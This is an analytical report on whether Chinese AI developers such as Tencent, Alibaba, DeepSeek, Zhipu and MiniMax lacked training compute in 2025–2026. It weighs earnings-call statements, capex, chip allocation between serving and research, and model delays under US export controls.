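The second mismatch probably arose because Tencent was adding chips that suited inference better than training. A cloud company can earn more by renting out more of these chips while its researchers still wait for ones better suited to training.

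"Internal use" is also much broader than training. Mitchell's list included the Hunyuan models, AI agents in WeChat, the Yuanbao chatbot, advertising, games, WorkBuddy and a coding tool. Tencent does not publish how it divides its chips among these uses, so its statement that it had enough for internal use could be true even if its model team wanted many more. A cloud shortage would be more worrying at a company that served its cloud customers first.

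### Pressures on what executives tell investors

Tencent's past figures are more reliable than its forecasts. An auditor reviewed its accounts for the first half of 2026 but did not do a full audit. Tencent (2026) warns in its August press release that forward-looking statements may prove incorrect and that investors should not rely on them unduly. Lau's expectation of a delay and Mitchell's confidence in domestic supply are both forward-looking statements.

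Political pressure gives executives a reason to be vague about which chips they use. Gülen reports that in 2025 the United States added Tencent to its list of "Chinese military companies", a label Tencent disputes. Beijing had recently required Chinese companies to buy domestic AI hardware, according to The Decoder, so executives also had a reason to praise Chinese chips.

Investor pressure changed direction between the two November calls. In 2025 investors worried that Tencent was spending too little, and a chip shortage was a convenient explanation for spending less than its peers. Citi's analysts called capex "the only possible disappointment" in Tencent's third-quarter results, according to Tiger Brokers' *Tencent Posts Strong Profit, Revenue Growth on Game Demand, AI Push*. As late as May 2026, a UBS analyst told executives that many global peers put 80% to 100% of their operating cash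 flow into AI capex, compared with about 35% at Tencent.

By November 2026 the cost of AI had become the greater worry. Tencent had gone from 58.2 billion yuan of net cash in June to 13.7 billion of net debt in September, and its new AI products had reduced quarterly operating profit by about 15.2 billion. Executives now needed to show that the spending would pay off, and their confidence about inference on domestic chips helped them do so. Lau's warning about training is more credible because it did not help them make that case, though it also gave Tencent an excuse in case its next model was late.

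## What do Alibaba's earnings calls show about its chip supply?

Alibaba owns the shopping sites Taobao and Tmall, runs a large cloud business, develops the Qwen models and designs AI chips through its subsidiary T-Head. It therefore both sells and uses computing power. From November 2025, its executives repeatedly told investors that customers wanted more compute than Alibaba could supply. A year later, they lowered their forecast for cloud growth after new export rules. These statements are good evidence that the cloud business was short of chips, but much weaker evidence about Qwen, because Alibaba does not disclose how it divides its chips between customers and training.

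### The 380-billion-yuan plan

In February 2025 Alibaba announced that it would spend more than 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports that this was more than it had spent on them in the previous ten years. By November 2025 the plan already looked small, and Alibaba said it might expand the plan, according to TechNode's *Alibaba CEO says AI bubble unlikely in next three years* (2025). In its results that month, Alibaba reported about 120 billion yuan of AI and cloud capex over the previous four quarters.

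The table shows three later quarters, with money in billions of yuan. The 2025 figures for cash flow and cloud growth come from AllMind's *Q2 2026 Alibaba Group Holding Ltd Earnings Call*, a transcript. Those for June 2026 come from another transcript, StatementDog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. (Alibaba's financial year ends in March, so its first quarter of 2027 ended in June 2026.)

| Quarter ending | Capex | Free cash flow | Growth in cloud revenue |
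|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 31.5 | −21.8 | 34% |
| June 2026 | 67.8 | −44.7 | 45% |
| September 2026 | 50.5 | −34.5 | 53% |

The growth rates are not perfectly comparable because Alibaba merged T-Head into its cloud segment in the June 2026 quarter. The merger probably made little difference, since the cloud business without T-Head also grew 45% in that quarter.

凤凰网 counts more than 244 billion yuan of capex in the six quarters to September 2026, which is 64% of the planned spending in half the planned time. Alibaba's own figures give a similar total of about 240 billion. Executives said in August that the company had spent 190 billion by the end of June, and it spent another 50.5 billion in the next quarter.

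Subtracting the three quarters in the table from the total leaves about 94 billion yuan for the other three, or roughly 31 billion each. Capex therefore averaged a little over 30 billion a quarter for a year, then more than doubled in the June 2026 quarter.

A shortage of equipment could explain the slow year. Alibaba told investors in November 2025 that its investment could not keep up with demand, according to the summary in StatementDog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. But managers may have put food delivery first. Alibaba was fighting a price war in that business, which cost it about 35 billion yuan in the September 2025 quarter, more than its capex for the quarter.

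Still, Alibaba could probably have afforded both. It held 521 billion yuan in cash and other liquid investments at the end of March 2026. In August 2025, its executives said they had the resources to invest heavily in AI and consumer services at the same time, according to StatementDog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*.

### Forecasts of continuing scarcity

In November 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, predicted that AI resources would remain in short supply for three years, and gave this as a reason not to fear an AI bubble. By August 2026 Alibaba executives were telling analysts that the industry expected the shortage of AI compute to last until at least 2030.

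Both forecasts were about the whole industry. An American cloud company could plausibly have made them too, so they are weak evidence that export controls were the cause. Alibaba also benefits when customers believe that compute is scarce. In August its finance chief, Toby Xu, attributed part of the cloud segment's higher profit margin to stronger pricing power in a tight market.

Alibaba's cloud business kept growing despite the shortage. Morningstar noted that in November 2025 Alibaba told investors to expect "high" cloud growth in the coming quarters and no longer promised "accelerating" growth. Growth accelerated anyway, to 36% in the next quarter and 53% by September 2026. Alibaba was adding capacity quickly, but demand grew even faster.

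According to StatementDog's summary of the November 2025 call, executives also said scarce compute would go first to improving Alibaba's base models and then to inference, where resources would be allocated to customers according to their value. If Alibaba followed this order, a shortage would affect cloud customers before Qwen's researchers.

That seems to conflict with Lin Junyang's remark two months later that delivery used most of his team's compute. Both statements could be true, since the research team could get new chips first and still use fewer of them than customers did. Alibaba may also have applied the priority less strictly than it described to investors.

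### When a server costs twice as much

In May 2026, Alibaba's executives said that none of its AI chips were idle, that supply trailed demand, and that a new server cost twice as much as a year earlier. The price rise matters more for Alibaba than for Tencent because Alibaba's capital spending grew much less.

Capex in the September 2026 quarter was 60% higher than a year earlier, up from 31.5 billion yuan to 50.5 billion. If every server cost twice as much and Alibaba bought the same mix of equipment, then:

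servers bought, relative to a year earlier = 1.6 ÷ 2 = 0.8

Alibaba would have spent 60% more but bought 20% fewer servers. Its total stock of servers would still have grown, because the purchases would have added to the servers it already had.

The real figure could be higher or lower. New servers may be more powerful than last year's. If they were 25% more powerful, 0.8 times as many would add the same computing power as before (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). T-Head's chips could also make the average server cheaper, since Alibaba expects its profit margins to improve as these chips replace other suppliers'.

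However, Alibaba's spending on ordinary processors (CPUs) leaves less money for AI chips. An AI agent that searches websites or runs programs needs both. Alibaba gave purchases of CPUs for agents as one reason for its higher capex, along with expanding capacity and rising component prices.

Capex also covers buildings, whose cost may not have doubled. If Alibaba spent 6.3 billion yuan on buildings in both quarters, its spending on servers rose from 25.2 billion to 44.2 billion yuan, a factor of 1.75. At double the price per server, it would have bought about 12% fewer servers.

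Delivery timing may matter most in a single quarter. In August, executives warned analysts not to multiply the June quarter's capex by four, because hardware arrives unevenly. Alibaba's capex fell about 25% between the June and September quarters, to below Tencent's, but this could be because many servers had arrived early. The two quarters average 59.1 billion yuan, which is a better guide to the pace of spending.

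Alibaba's sales suggest that its usable capacity was growing. Revenue from AI-related cloud products rose about 44%, from 12.4 billion yuan in the June quarter to 17.9 billion in the September quarter. Higher prices and better software probably account for part of the increase.

### What full use proves

If no card was idle, demand at Alibaba's current prices was enough to keep all its chips in use. Alibaba would be unlikely to have a large unused reserve, and any new project would have to wait for more chips or take them from another use.

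In August 2026, executives said that Nvidia V100 chips bought in 2018 were still running at full capacity, according to StatementDog's transcript of the interpreted call. Writing in Chinese, 李 reports in *阿里电话会：AI年化收入突破495亿，平头哥芯片下半年将持续放量，Capex投入三年内回本* that the V100s and the A100s bought in 2020 were only close to full load. Old chips use more electricity and space for the same work, so a company with plenty of new ones would normally start to retire them. Their continued use is better evidence of scarcity than the general claim that no card was idle.

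But a chip counted as in use can be idle most of the time. A cloud provider may count a chip as occupied once a customer has rented it, even if the customer's software runs for only an hour a day. Alibaba's engineers have studied how to pool GPUs to reduce wasted capacity.

Full use also doesn't show how a company divides its chips between customers and training. A company with 100,000 chips could assign 90,000 to customers and 10,000 to training, or 50,000 to each, and no chip would be idle either way. Researchers can nearly always find another experiment to run on a spare chip, so a company that trains models would tend to report full use whether its training team had too few chips or plenty. Such a report is therefore very weak evidence of a training shortage, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

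A Citigroup analyst asked in August how Alibaba divided its capex among uses such as training. The executives answered at length about returns on investment but gave no breakdown.

According to AllMind's *Q3 2026 Alibaba Group Holding Ltd Earnings Call*, T-Head had shipped a total of 470,000 AI chips by February 2026, and more than 60% of them served outside customers. That left fewer than 188,000 for all of Alibaba's own uses, including its shops, its chatbot and training Qwen. But these figures cover only T-Head's chips. Alibaba could have rented out most of those and kept its Nvidia chips for its own researchers, since Nvidia's may be better for training.

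Alibaba's accounts also put an upper limit on the cost of training Qwen. Since June 2026 Alibaba has reported its model laboratories, the Qwen chatbot and its office software as one segment. In the September quarter the segment had revenue of 4.4 billion yuan and an adjusted loss of 10.5 billion, so its costs were about 14.9 billion. Training Qwen cannot have cost more than that in the quarter if Alibaba charges the segment in full for the chips it uses. The actual cost was probably much lower, because the total also includes staff, marketing and inference for the chatbot.

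Customers use some of the chips they rent from Alibaba for training rather than inference. Alibaba attributes part of its cloud growth to AI laboratories that train models on its servers. Chips rented to these laboratories are unavailable to Qwen but still add to Chinese developers' total training compute.

### The lower outlook of November 2026

Alibaba reported its September-quarter results on 19 November 2026, the day the American rule on overseas rental took effect. Cloud revenue rose 53% to 61 billion yuan, and revenue from outside customers rose 64%. The first analyst to speak asked whether Alibaba could still grow cloud revenue by more than 50% in the next financial year, given the rule.

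Wu said he now expected growth of 30% to 45%. He attributed the change to the new export controls, which would affect Alibaba's products and services in 2027, and to uncertainty about supply. Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) reports that the target "remains" 30% to 45%, but 财新网 and 凤凰网 both describe a cut, and 凤凰网 gives the earlier figure as 50%. The analyst's question also supports a cut.

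Wu added that Alibaba might lower its goal of running data centres with a combined power capacity of more than 20 gigawatts worldwide by 2032. Alibaba had announced the goal only two months earlier, on 22 September (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba targets 20 GW of global data-center capacity by 2032*). The goal was ambitious, because Goldman Sachs and others put Alibaba's capacity at about 4 to 6 gigawatts at the time, according to 钛媒体's *吴泳铭首先要给20GW“找工作”*.

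A target in gigawatts is only a rough measure of computing power. If Chinese chips do less computation per watt than the foreign chips they replace, Alibaba would need more than 20 gigawatts to get the computing power it had planned. Cutting the target while switching to such chips would then reduce its planned computing power by a larger percentage than the cut in gigawatts.

Reports of the spending plans also conflict. Yicai Global writes that Alibaba is moving past its period of heaviest investment. 饶 and 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调* both report that the heaviest phase will be 2027 and the first half of 2028. This second account is more likely to be right, because Wu also expected cash flow to turn positive only in the second half of 2028. Alibaba could spend less by 2032 than planned and still spend heavily on Chinese chips in the next two years.

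Wu presented the slowdown as temporary. He said domestic compute was developing faster than management had expected and that cloud growth should return to 50% or more in 2028, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：国产算力进度超预期 2028年阿里云将恢复50%以上增长* (2026). He also kept the goal of $100 billion in annual cloud revenue from outside customers by 2030.

The lower forecast is the strongest evidence of a supply constraint in any of these calls, because it hurt Alibaba. Its American shares rose by more than 3% after the results but ended the day 1.26% lower. Executives who only wanted to make their products look scarce could have done so without cutting their growth target.

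The export rule explains the timing better, though saving money may have been a secondary motive. In August, executives calculated that the AI business could fund itself if it grew by less than about 33% a year, and the new range extends just below that figure. But they also said that they preferred to grow faster. Alibaba raised HK$80 billion for AI that month by selling shares, and it gave no sign then of wanting to slow down.

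Even so, Alibaba cut its cloud sales forecast but announced no delay to Qwen, whereas Tencent's Martin Lau had warned a day earlier that his company's next model might be late. Wu said T-Head's best chips would go first to Alibaba's own model development and its closest partners. He said Alibaba would also buy chips from other Chinese companies for inference. These choices fit the priorities from November 2025, in which Qwen comes before most cloud customers.

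### How much of Qwen's training runs on Alibaba's own chips?

Wu also said on the November call that Qwen was already training its next-generation model on T-Head's chips. The Chinese text in 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会：正使用自研芯片训练下一代新模型，AI产品年化收入已超过100亿美元* (2026) doesn't specify the share of the work, number of chips or stage of training. Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026) can give the impression that all the training runs on T-Head's chips.

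Wu's other remarks point to a smaller role. 第一财经 reports him saying that infrastructure based on Alibaba's own chips would "gradually" take on training and inference. 时代财经's *吴泳铭：2027年后阿里绝大部分新增AI芯片将由平头哥和国产芯片供应* (2026) reports him saying that T-Head's new generation of chips would fully support training extremely large models in the first quarter of 2027. He also spoke of a future in which Alibaba, its partners and its customers would train most of their models entirely on domestic chips.

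T-Head's timetable supports this reading. Its current chip, the Zhenwu M890, went on sale in August 2026 in supernodes that Alibaba promoted for inference on models with more than two trillion parameters. The next chip, the V900, is three times as powerful. T-Head plans to start mass production in the first quarter of 2027 and to offer large V900 clusters commercially in the second. Training in November 2026 must therefore have relied mainly on the M890 or older chips, apart from any early V900 samples.

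The size of Qwen's models makes a complete switch harder. Qwen4 Max, released in September 2026, has 2.4 trillion parameters, and Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion. Alibaba could be using T-Head's chips for experiments, smaller versions or post-training, and foreign chips for most of the pre-training. It could also have started the main run on T-Head's chips and plan to move it to V900s later. Wu's statement is compatible with all of these possibilities, so it shows only that Alibaba does some of the training on T-Head's chips.

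Even that would be a real change. 凤凰网 notes that Chinese developers had usually trained their models on foreign chips and used domestic ones for inference. If T-Head's chips can handle part of the training, an American restriction on Nvidia's chips would set Qwen back less than it would have a year earlier.

Wu had a commercial reason to emphasize the achievement, because Alibaba was preparing to list T-Head's shares separately. A chip that can train a leading model is worth more to investors than one that can only run it. A technical report on the next Qwen model could settle how far the change has gone if it listed the chip type and chip-hours for each stage of training.

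## Does a shortage of serving capacity mean a shortage of training compute?

A shortage of serving capacity is weak evidence of a shortage of training compute. A company whose users face queues may have already moved chips from research to serving, or it may have left its researchers' chips alone and let users wait. Accounts from Zhipu and MiniMax suggest that researchers can still have compute while users wait, since both companies spent several times as much on research computing as on serving in 2025. DeepSeek moved chips between serving and research every day in early 2025, but training its V3 model on the chips freed at night would have taken most of a year.

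### Three ways to meet rising demand

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and uses 6,000 for training and 4,000 for serving. Demand then grows until serving needs 6,000 chips.

| Response | Chips for training | Chips for serving | What users notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 2,000 chips from training | 4,000 | 6,000 | Nothing |
| Rent 2,000 more chips | 6,000 | 6,000 | Nothing |
| Ration users | 6,000 | 4,000 | Queues, quotas or closed sales |

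Training loses compute only in the first row, where the company moves chips from training to serving and users notice nothing. If an identical company rationed its users instead, an outsider who judged the two by their queues would wrongly conclude that the rationing company was the one that had cut its training.

A queue makes an overall chip shortage more likely, and a company with a severe shortage will probably both ration users and take some chips from research. But a queue also shows that the company has not moved enough chips to clear it. Because these two effects work against each other, rationing is weaker evidence of a shortage of training compute than of a shortage of chips in general.

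### When the same chip can do both jobs

The choice between moving chips and rationing users exists only if the chips suit both jobs. Nvidia's H20 is much better at serving than at training:

| | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 989 trillion | 148 trillion |
| Memory | 80 gigabytes | 96 gigabytes |
| Memory speed, per second | 3.35 terabytes | 4.0 terabytes |

To write a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A 16-bit parameter takes up 2 bytes and needs about 2 operations per token, so a chip that handles several requests together does roughly one operation per request for each byte it reads. Arithmetic becomes the bottleneck when the number of simultaneous requests exceeds:

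operations per second ÷ bytes read per second

Memory speed limits the H20 when it handles fewer than 37 requests at once, and the H800 when it handles fewer than about 295. Below 37 requests, the H20 is about 19% faster. With several hundred requests at once, the H800 is nearly seven times as fast.

Real servers also read a separate key-value cache for each conversation, so memory speed matters even under heavy load, which helps the H20. But a chip processes the tokens of a long prompt together, so the H20 is slow at processing long documents.

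Training also processes thousands of tokens at once, so its speed depends mainly on how fast the chips do arithmetic. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million H800-hours, or about 57 days on 2,048 chips. If arithmetic speed were the only difference, the same number of H20s would need about 380 days.

Training speed also depends on the links between chips. Many large models consist of "experts", groups of parameters that sit on different chips, and each token has to be sent to the right experts and back. According to Nvidia, this exchange happens at every layer in every training step, so small delays add up until extra chips no longer speed up the work. Nvidia has a reason to stress this because it sells tightly linked systems, but DeepSeek also listed the links between chips as a hardware limit, along with memory capacity and computing efficiency, in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025).

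Serving a large model can also require fast links between servers. According to 智东西, DeepSeek spread V3's experts over several servers to process more requests together. But a provider can run many separate groups of servers, and a slow group delays only its own users, whereas one slow link in a large training run can hold up every chip.

Many Chinese-designed chips have less arithmetic power than Nvidia's best and need different software, so engineers have to rewrite the low-level routines that run a model on each type of chip. Zhipu, which trades in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas Technology, did this for its GLM-5 model. Its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* states that its models run inference on domestic chips about as efficiently as on top international ones. A Chinese company has an incentive to say this, and Zhipu did not make the same claim about training.

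Chips suited to inference can still help with part of training. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. Producing those attempts is inference. Zhipu's training software separates this step from the updates to the model, so in principle the company could produce attempts on domestic chips and update the model on Nvidia chips.

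Contracts can also prevent a company from adding or moving chips. MiniMax, a Shanghai developer of chatbots and video generators, buys computing from Alibaba under an agreement that caps its annual spending. It had to revise those caps in August 2026, according to its *Revision of Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions*. A company that reserves a cluster for a fixed period may have more training chips than it needs one month and too few serving chips the next.

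### Training abroad and serving at home

Training can take place far from a company's users, because the developer needs to send home only the parameter file once a run is finished. Kimi K3's file is 1.56 terabytes, which would take about 21 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Serving, by contrast, involves a constant exchange with users, who want quick replies, and China restricts the transfer of some personal data abroad.

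A Chinese company therefore has good reason to rent Nvidia chips abroad for training and serve Chinese users on whatever chips it has at home. Tencent's Martin Lau described roughly this division in November 2026, saying he expected the loss of advanced overseas compute to hurt training but not inference. 凤凰网 described a similar split between foreign and domestic chips as usual among Chinese developers.

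This evidence supports a general pattern but does not show where any particular model was trained. The pattern also has exceptions. Alibaba does some of Qwen's training on its own chips, and MiniMax earned 60.8% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first half of 2026, so it has reason to serve many users from abroad.

When a company does divide its work this way, its queues are weak evidence about its training compute. A shortage of Huawei chips could slow its chatbot while a training run in Malaysia continued normally. If the American rule on overseas rental then ended the Malaysian contract, training would stop, but Chinese users would not notice until the company failed to release its next model.

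### DeepSeek's chips by day and by night

DeepSeek has published the most detailed figures on chips moving between serving and training. Its post of about 1 March 2025 covers 24 hours at the end of February, just after the company reopened API sales. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, which reproduces the post, gives a peak of 278 nodes serving V3 and R1 and an average of 226.75. Each node had eight H800s, so DeepSeek used 2,224 chips for serving at the peak and 1,814 on average.

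At $2 per chip-hour, running 1,814 chips for a day costs $87,072, exactly the amount DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek probably calculated the cost from the number of chips, so the match shows that the numbers were copied correctly but does not independently confirm them.

The gap between the peak and the average gives the amount of computing that DeepSeek could free for research by moving nodes at night:

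freed chip-hours per day = (2,224 − 1,814) × 24 = 9,840

days needed to train V3 = 2,788,000 ÷ 9,840 ≈ 283

DeepSeek trained the real V3 in far less time. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that pre-training took less than two months on 2,048 H800s. It also breaks down the chip-hours by stage, which shows what the freed chips could have been useful for.

| Stage of V3's training | Chip-hours | Days of freed computing needed |
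|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | 271 |
| Extending the context | 119,000 | 12 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | 0.5 |

The chip-hours freed in one day would have been enough for all of V3's post-training. Post-training that used 10% as much compute as pre-training, a share DeepSeek later exceeded with V3.2, would take about four weeks of freed chip-hours. The chips freed at night were therefore useful for post-training and small experiments, but they could not replace a dedicated pre-training cluster.

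The calculation assumes that the day was typical, that peak use equalled the whole serving pool, and that every chip not serving users did useful research. The last assumption overstates the compute available for research, because engineers lose time switching between jobs. If all the freed chip-hours fell within the eight hours of DeepSeek's night discount, about 1,230 chips would have been available each night. That is well below the 2,048 used for V3, and a training run on them would have had to stop every morning.

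The post shows that DeepSeek had at least 2,224 H800s, the number it used for inference at peak, but not how many chips it had in total. DeepSeek wrote that inference ran on "all nodes" at busy times, which could mean every node the company had or every node in the serving pool. The second reading is more likely, since DeepSeek also had A100s and the post counts only H800s. The peak number is close to the size of V3's training cluster, so DeepSeek may have switched that cluster to serving after it finished the model. It could equally have kept the cluster for research and served users on other H800s.

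DeepSeek served both models entirely on H800s, so serving and training competed for the same type of chip. Each H800 used for serving could otherwise have helped train the next model. A company with enough H20s for its users would have had good reason to save its H800s for training.

DeepSeek's figures also suggest how much revenue it would have given up by keeping chips in research during the sales pause. At R1's full price, the day's tokens would have earned about $13 per chip-hour of serving, compared with a cost of $2. Actual sales would have earned less, but if DeepSeek had H800s in research that month, it was giving up a lot of money by leaving them there. Either it valued that research very highly, or it had few suitable chips left to move to serving.

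### What MiniMax and Zhipu spend on computing

Company accounts are better evidence about training than queues are, because they record research and serving separately. MiniMax and Zhipu published detailed accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

In its listing document, MiniMax counts cloud computing for training, experiments, evaluation and prototypes as research spending, and the computing that runs its commercial products as a cost of sales. Zhipu does not publish as direct a comparison of the two. Its cloud business had revenue of 190.4 million yuan and gross profit of 36.0 million in 2025, so serving cloud customers cost at most 154.4 million yuan, or about $21 million.

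*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts Zhipu's research compute spending at $216 million for the year to June 2025. The figure covers fees to outside suppliers but excludes research hardware that Zhipu owned.

| Company and period | Research computing | Serving | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, 2023 | $47.2 million | $4.1 million | 11.5 |
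| MiniMax, 2024 | $140.6 million | $26.0 million | 5.4 |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142.4 million | $38.0 million | 3.7 |
| Zhipu, 2025 (research: year to June) | $216 million | at most $21 million | about 10 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 2.8 |

The OpenAI figures come from Epoch AI, which relied on press reports about documents shown to investors in September 2024. The figures include projections for the last quarter and probably leave out Microsoft's spending on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

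MiniMax's ratio fell by two-thirds in under two years, but its research spending in the first nine months of 2025 was 38% higher than a year earlier. Its spending on serving doubled over the same period. The share that goes to training normally falls as a young company gains customers, so a falling share is poor evidence that users are crowding out research unless the amount spent on training also falls.

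Research's share of computing also seems to have fallen at OpenAI, which doesn't face export controls. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* gives a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports a commitment of about $50 billion for all computing in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion in 2025. If the two estimates are comparable, research took a little over half of OpenAI's computing budget in 2025, down from nearly three-quarters in 2024.

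### The same companies during the shortage of 2026

The 2025 ratios mostly predate the worst of the shortage. Zhipu wrote in its annual results that demand for computing power had exceeded supply since February 2026, and it had already capped sales of its coding plan in January.

MiniMax spent more on research in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. It spent $252.8 million in 2025, according to a copy of the results carried by the Malaysian newspaper Kosmo. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports $296.9 million for the half-year. MiniMax attributed the increase mainly to computing for training but did not give the exact amount.

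MiniMax's accounts still allow a rough minimum estimate of its spending on research computing. Even if all $68.9 million of its pay bill for the half-year went to research staff, that leaves $228 million of other research spending, and in earlier years nearly all such spending went on cloud computing. Its total cost of sales was $95.8 million, so MiniMax spent more than twice as much on research computing as on serving.

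Higher prices could account for much of the growth in spending. If research computing took the same share of MiniMax's research spending in the first half of 2025 as it did over the first nine months, the company spent about $98 million on it in that half. The 2026 minimum is 2.3 times as much. If the price of computing had doubled, as Alibaba said the price of servers had, MiniMax would have obtained only about 16% more computing. Its researchers probably did not lose computing, but the amount they had may have grown far less than spending did.

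Zhipu's case is less clear. At its 2025 ratio of research to serving compute, it could have doubled its serving capacity by moving about a tenth of its research compute to serving. It capped sales instead, which suggests that it was protecting its research, or that its research chips were unsuitable for serving or too far from its users. But demand soon more than doubled by a wide margin. Caixin's *Zhipu Revenue Rises Nearly 400% as Cloud Business Gains Ground* (2026) reports that revenue rose 399.7% to 954 million yuan in the first half of 2026 as customers shifted towards cloud services.

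If cloud services had brought in all of that revenue at the 2025 profit margin, serving would have cost about 774 million yuan in six months. The true cost was probably lower, since Zhipu also sells models that run on customers' own hardware. A year earlier, Zhipu had spent nearly 1.6 billion yuan on research in six months, more than 70% of it (at least about 1.1 billion yuan) on computing services, according to Jiemian's *China's Zhipu AI debuts in Hong Kong*. So by mid-2026, Zhipu could no longer have doubled its serving without a large cut to research, unless its research budget had also grown a great deal. The cap is therefore better evidence that Zhipu was protecting its training compute in January than that it was doing so in July.

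Zhipu's accounts also show why capital spending can be a misleading measure of computing power. Its capital spending fell 84% in 2025, to 74.7 million yuan, even though its spending on computing grew and its research spending rose 45%. The company had leased much of its equipment in 2024, which counted as capital spending. In 2025 it switched mainly to buying computing as a service, which did not.

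### Why a squeeze would affect experiments first

Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took only 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget, 12.3% of Zhipu's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

These are rough estimates because they rely on assumptions about how efficiently each company used its chips and what it paid for them. The paper also gives MiniMax's research computing as $141 million, which is the figure for calendar 2024. MiniMax's accounts imply about $180 million for the four quarters the paper says it used. The paper's estimate for MiniMax's largest video model fits the higher figure better, so the error probably affects the dollar amount but not the percentage.

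A company with such a budget can lose a lot of training compute and still finish its next model. Suppose Zhipu had 100 units of research compute, needed 12 for the final run, and then had to move 20 to serving users. It could still complete the run by cutting its other research from 88 units to 68, or 23%. The model would come out on time, but the company would have tested fewer ideas for the next one.

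Outsiders could easily miss a shortage of training compute. Even when a developer publishes the chip-hours used to train a model, the figure usually leaves out earlier experiments, as DeepSeek's does for V3. A developer that releases a model on schedule may therefore still have been short of training compute.

### How to tell squeezed training from protected training

Several observations would separate the two cases better than queues or closed sales:

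| Observation | If training is squeezed | If training is protected |
|---|---|---|
| Research computing, adjusted for prices | Falls, or grows much more slowly than planned | Keeps growing as planned |
| Chips that serve users | Include those best suited to training | Are mostly older, weaker or domestic |
| When researchers get chips | Mainly at night or between launches | At all hours, on their own cluster |
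| After new inference chips arrive | Research gets chips back | Queues shorten and research changes little |

The first row is the most useful because listed companies already publish much of the information it requires. A fall in research computing could also mean that a company had found cheaper methods or was spending less, so it is stronger evidence of a training shortage when the company has cash and its users are queuing. MiniMax had $1.3 billion in cash and investments in June 2026 and its research spending was still rising, which suggests that it was protecting its training compute.

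DeepSeek in February 2025 matches the squeezed column on chip type and partly on timing, though it may have had a separate research cluster that its post did not mention. Lin Junyang's remark about how much of Alibaba's compute went to delivery also suggests a squeeze.

The last row could soon provide a test. Huawei and Alibaba are both producing more chips suited to inference, and developers that had been serving users on Nvidia chips can now move that work to domestic ones. If a developer then reports a jump in training compute without buying more Nvidia chips, serving users had probably been taking up compute that it could have used for training.

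## Have chip shortages delayed new Chinese models?

Chip shortages have probably delayed new Chinese models, but the clearest delays had other causes as well. Zhipu missed its November 2026 date for GLM-5.5, and an insider partly blamed American safeguards against copying. The long wait for Moonshot's Kimi K4 was still only a forecast. DeepSeek took 16 months to replace its V3 model, and a shortage of training compute could explain some of that time. Late models are better evidence about training compute than usage limits are, although models also run late for reasons unrelated to chips.

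### What had slipped by late November 2026

On 26 November 2026 Reuters reported that two Chinese developers faced delays. The version in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), cites two unnamed people who said Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, that month but had not yet done so. One of them attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, the training of a model on another model's answers, and said the new American rule on overseas rental could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

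The forecast for Moonshot also comes from unnamed people. If the company lost all its overseas compute, the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | What had happened by 26 November | What insiders forecast |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.5 | Zhipu had moved its target from November to the end of the year | First quarter of 2027 or later, because of the rental rule |
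| Kimi K4 | No reported missed date | Around mid-2027, if Moonshot lost all overseas compute |

Zhipu was therefore the only company whose model was already late, by about a month. The rental rule is unlikely to have caused the delay, because it took effect only on 19 November. Zhipu was still training a model it had meant to release in November, so it was probably behind schedule before the rule appeared.

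Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, points out that all these claims come from insiders. They know the schedule, but they may prefer to blame Washington for a late product. Two sources reported the missed date, but only one gave the explanation for it.

Some coverage presented possible delays as definite. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent said its next model would be delayed, but Martin Lau had warned only that it might take longer.

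On 23 November Zhipu released a stopgap, GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. A developer short of chips might well release a stopgap like this, since improving an existing model takes much less compute than training one four times the size. But even a company with enough chips might do the same if its next model was late and its customers were impatient.

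### How safeguards against distillation can raise the need for compute

A model can learn to solve hard problems by studying worked solutions. A developer can collect those solutions from a stronger model or have its own model attempt each problem until it succeeds. The second method uses the developer's own chips:

tokens per usable solution = tokens per attempt ÷ chance of success

Suppose each attempt takes 20,000 tokens and the developer's model succeeds 1% of the time. It then needs 2 million tokens for each usable solution, or 2 trillion for a million problems. A stronger model that always succeeded, running on another company's chips, would need 20 billion tokens for the same problems.

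A model like DeepSeek's V4 Pro would need about 2 × 10²³ operations to generate 2 trillion tokens, or 2% of the compute used to pre-train V4 Pro. If the model succeeded only once in a thousand attempts, the figure would be 20%. If it never succeeded, extra chips would not help, and the developer would have to pay people to write solutions.

This extra work is inference, so if a developer lost access to answers from American models, its training could compete more directly with its users for chips, unless it had spare domestic chips.

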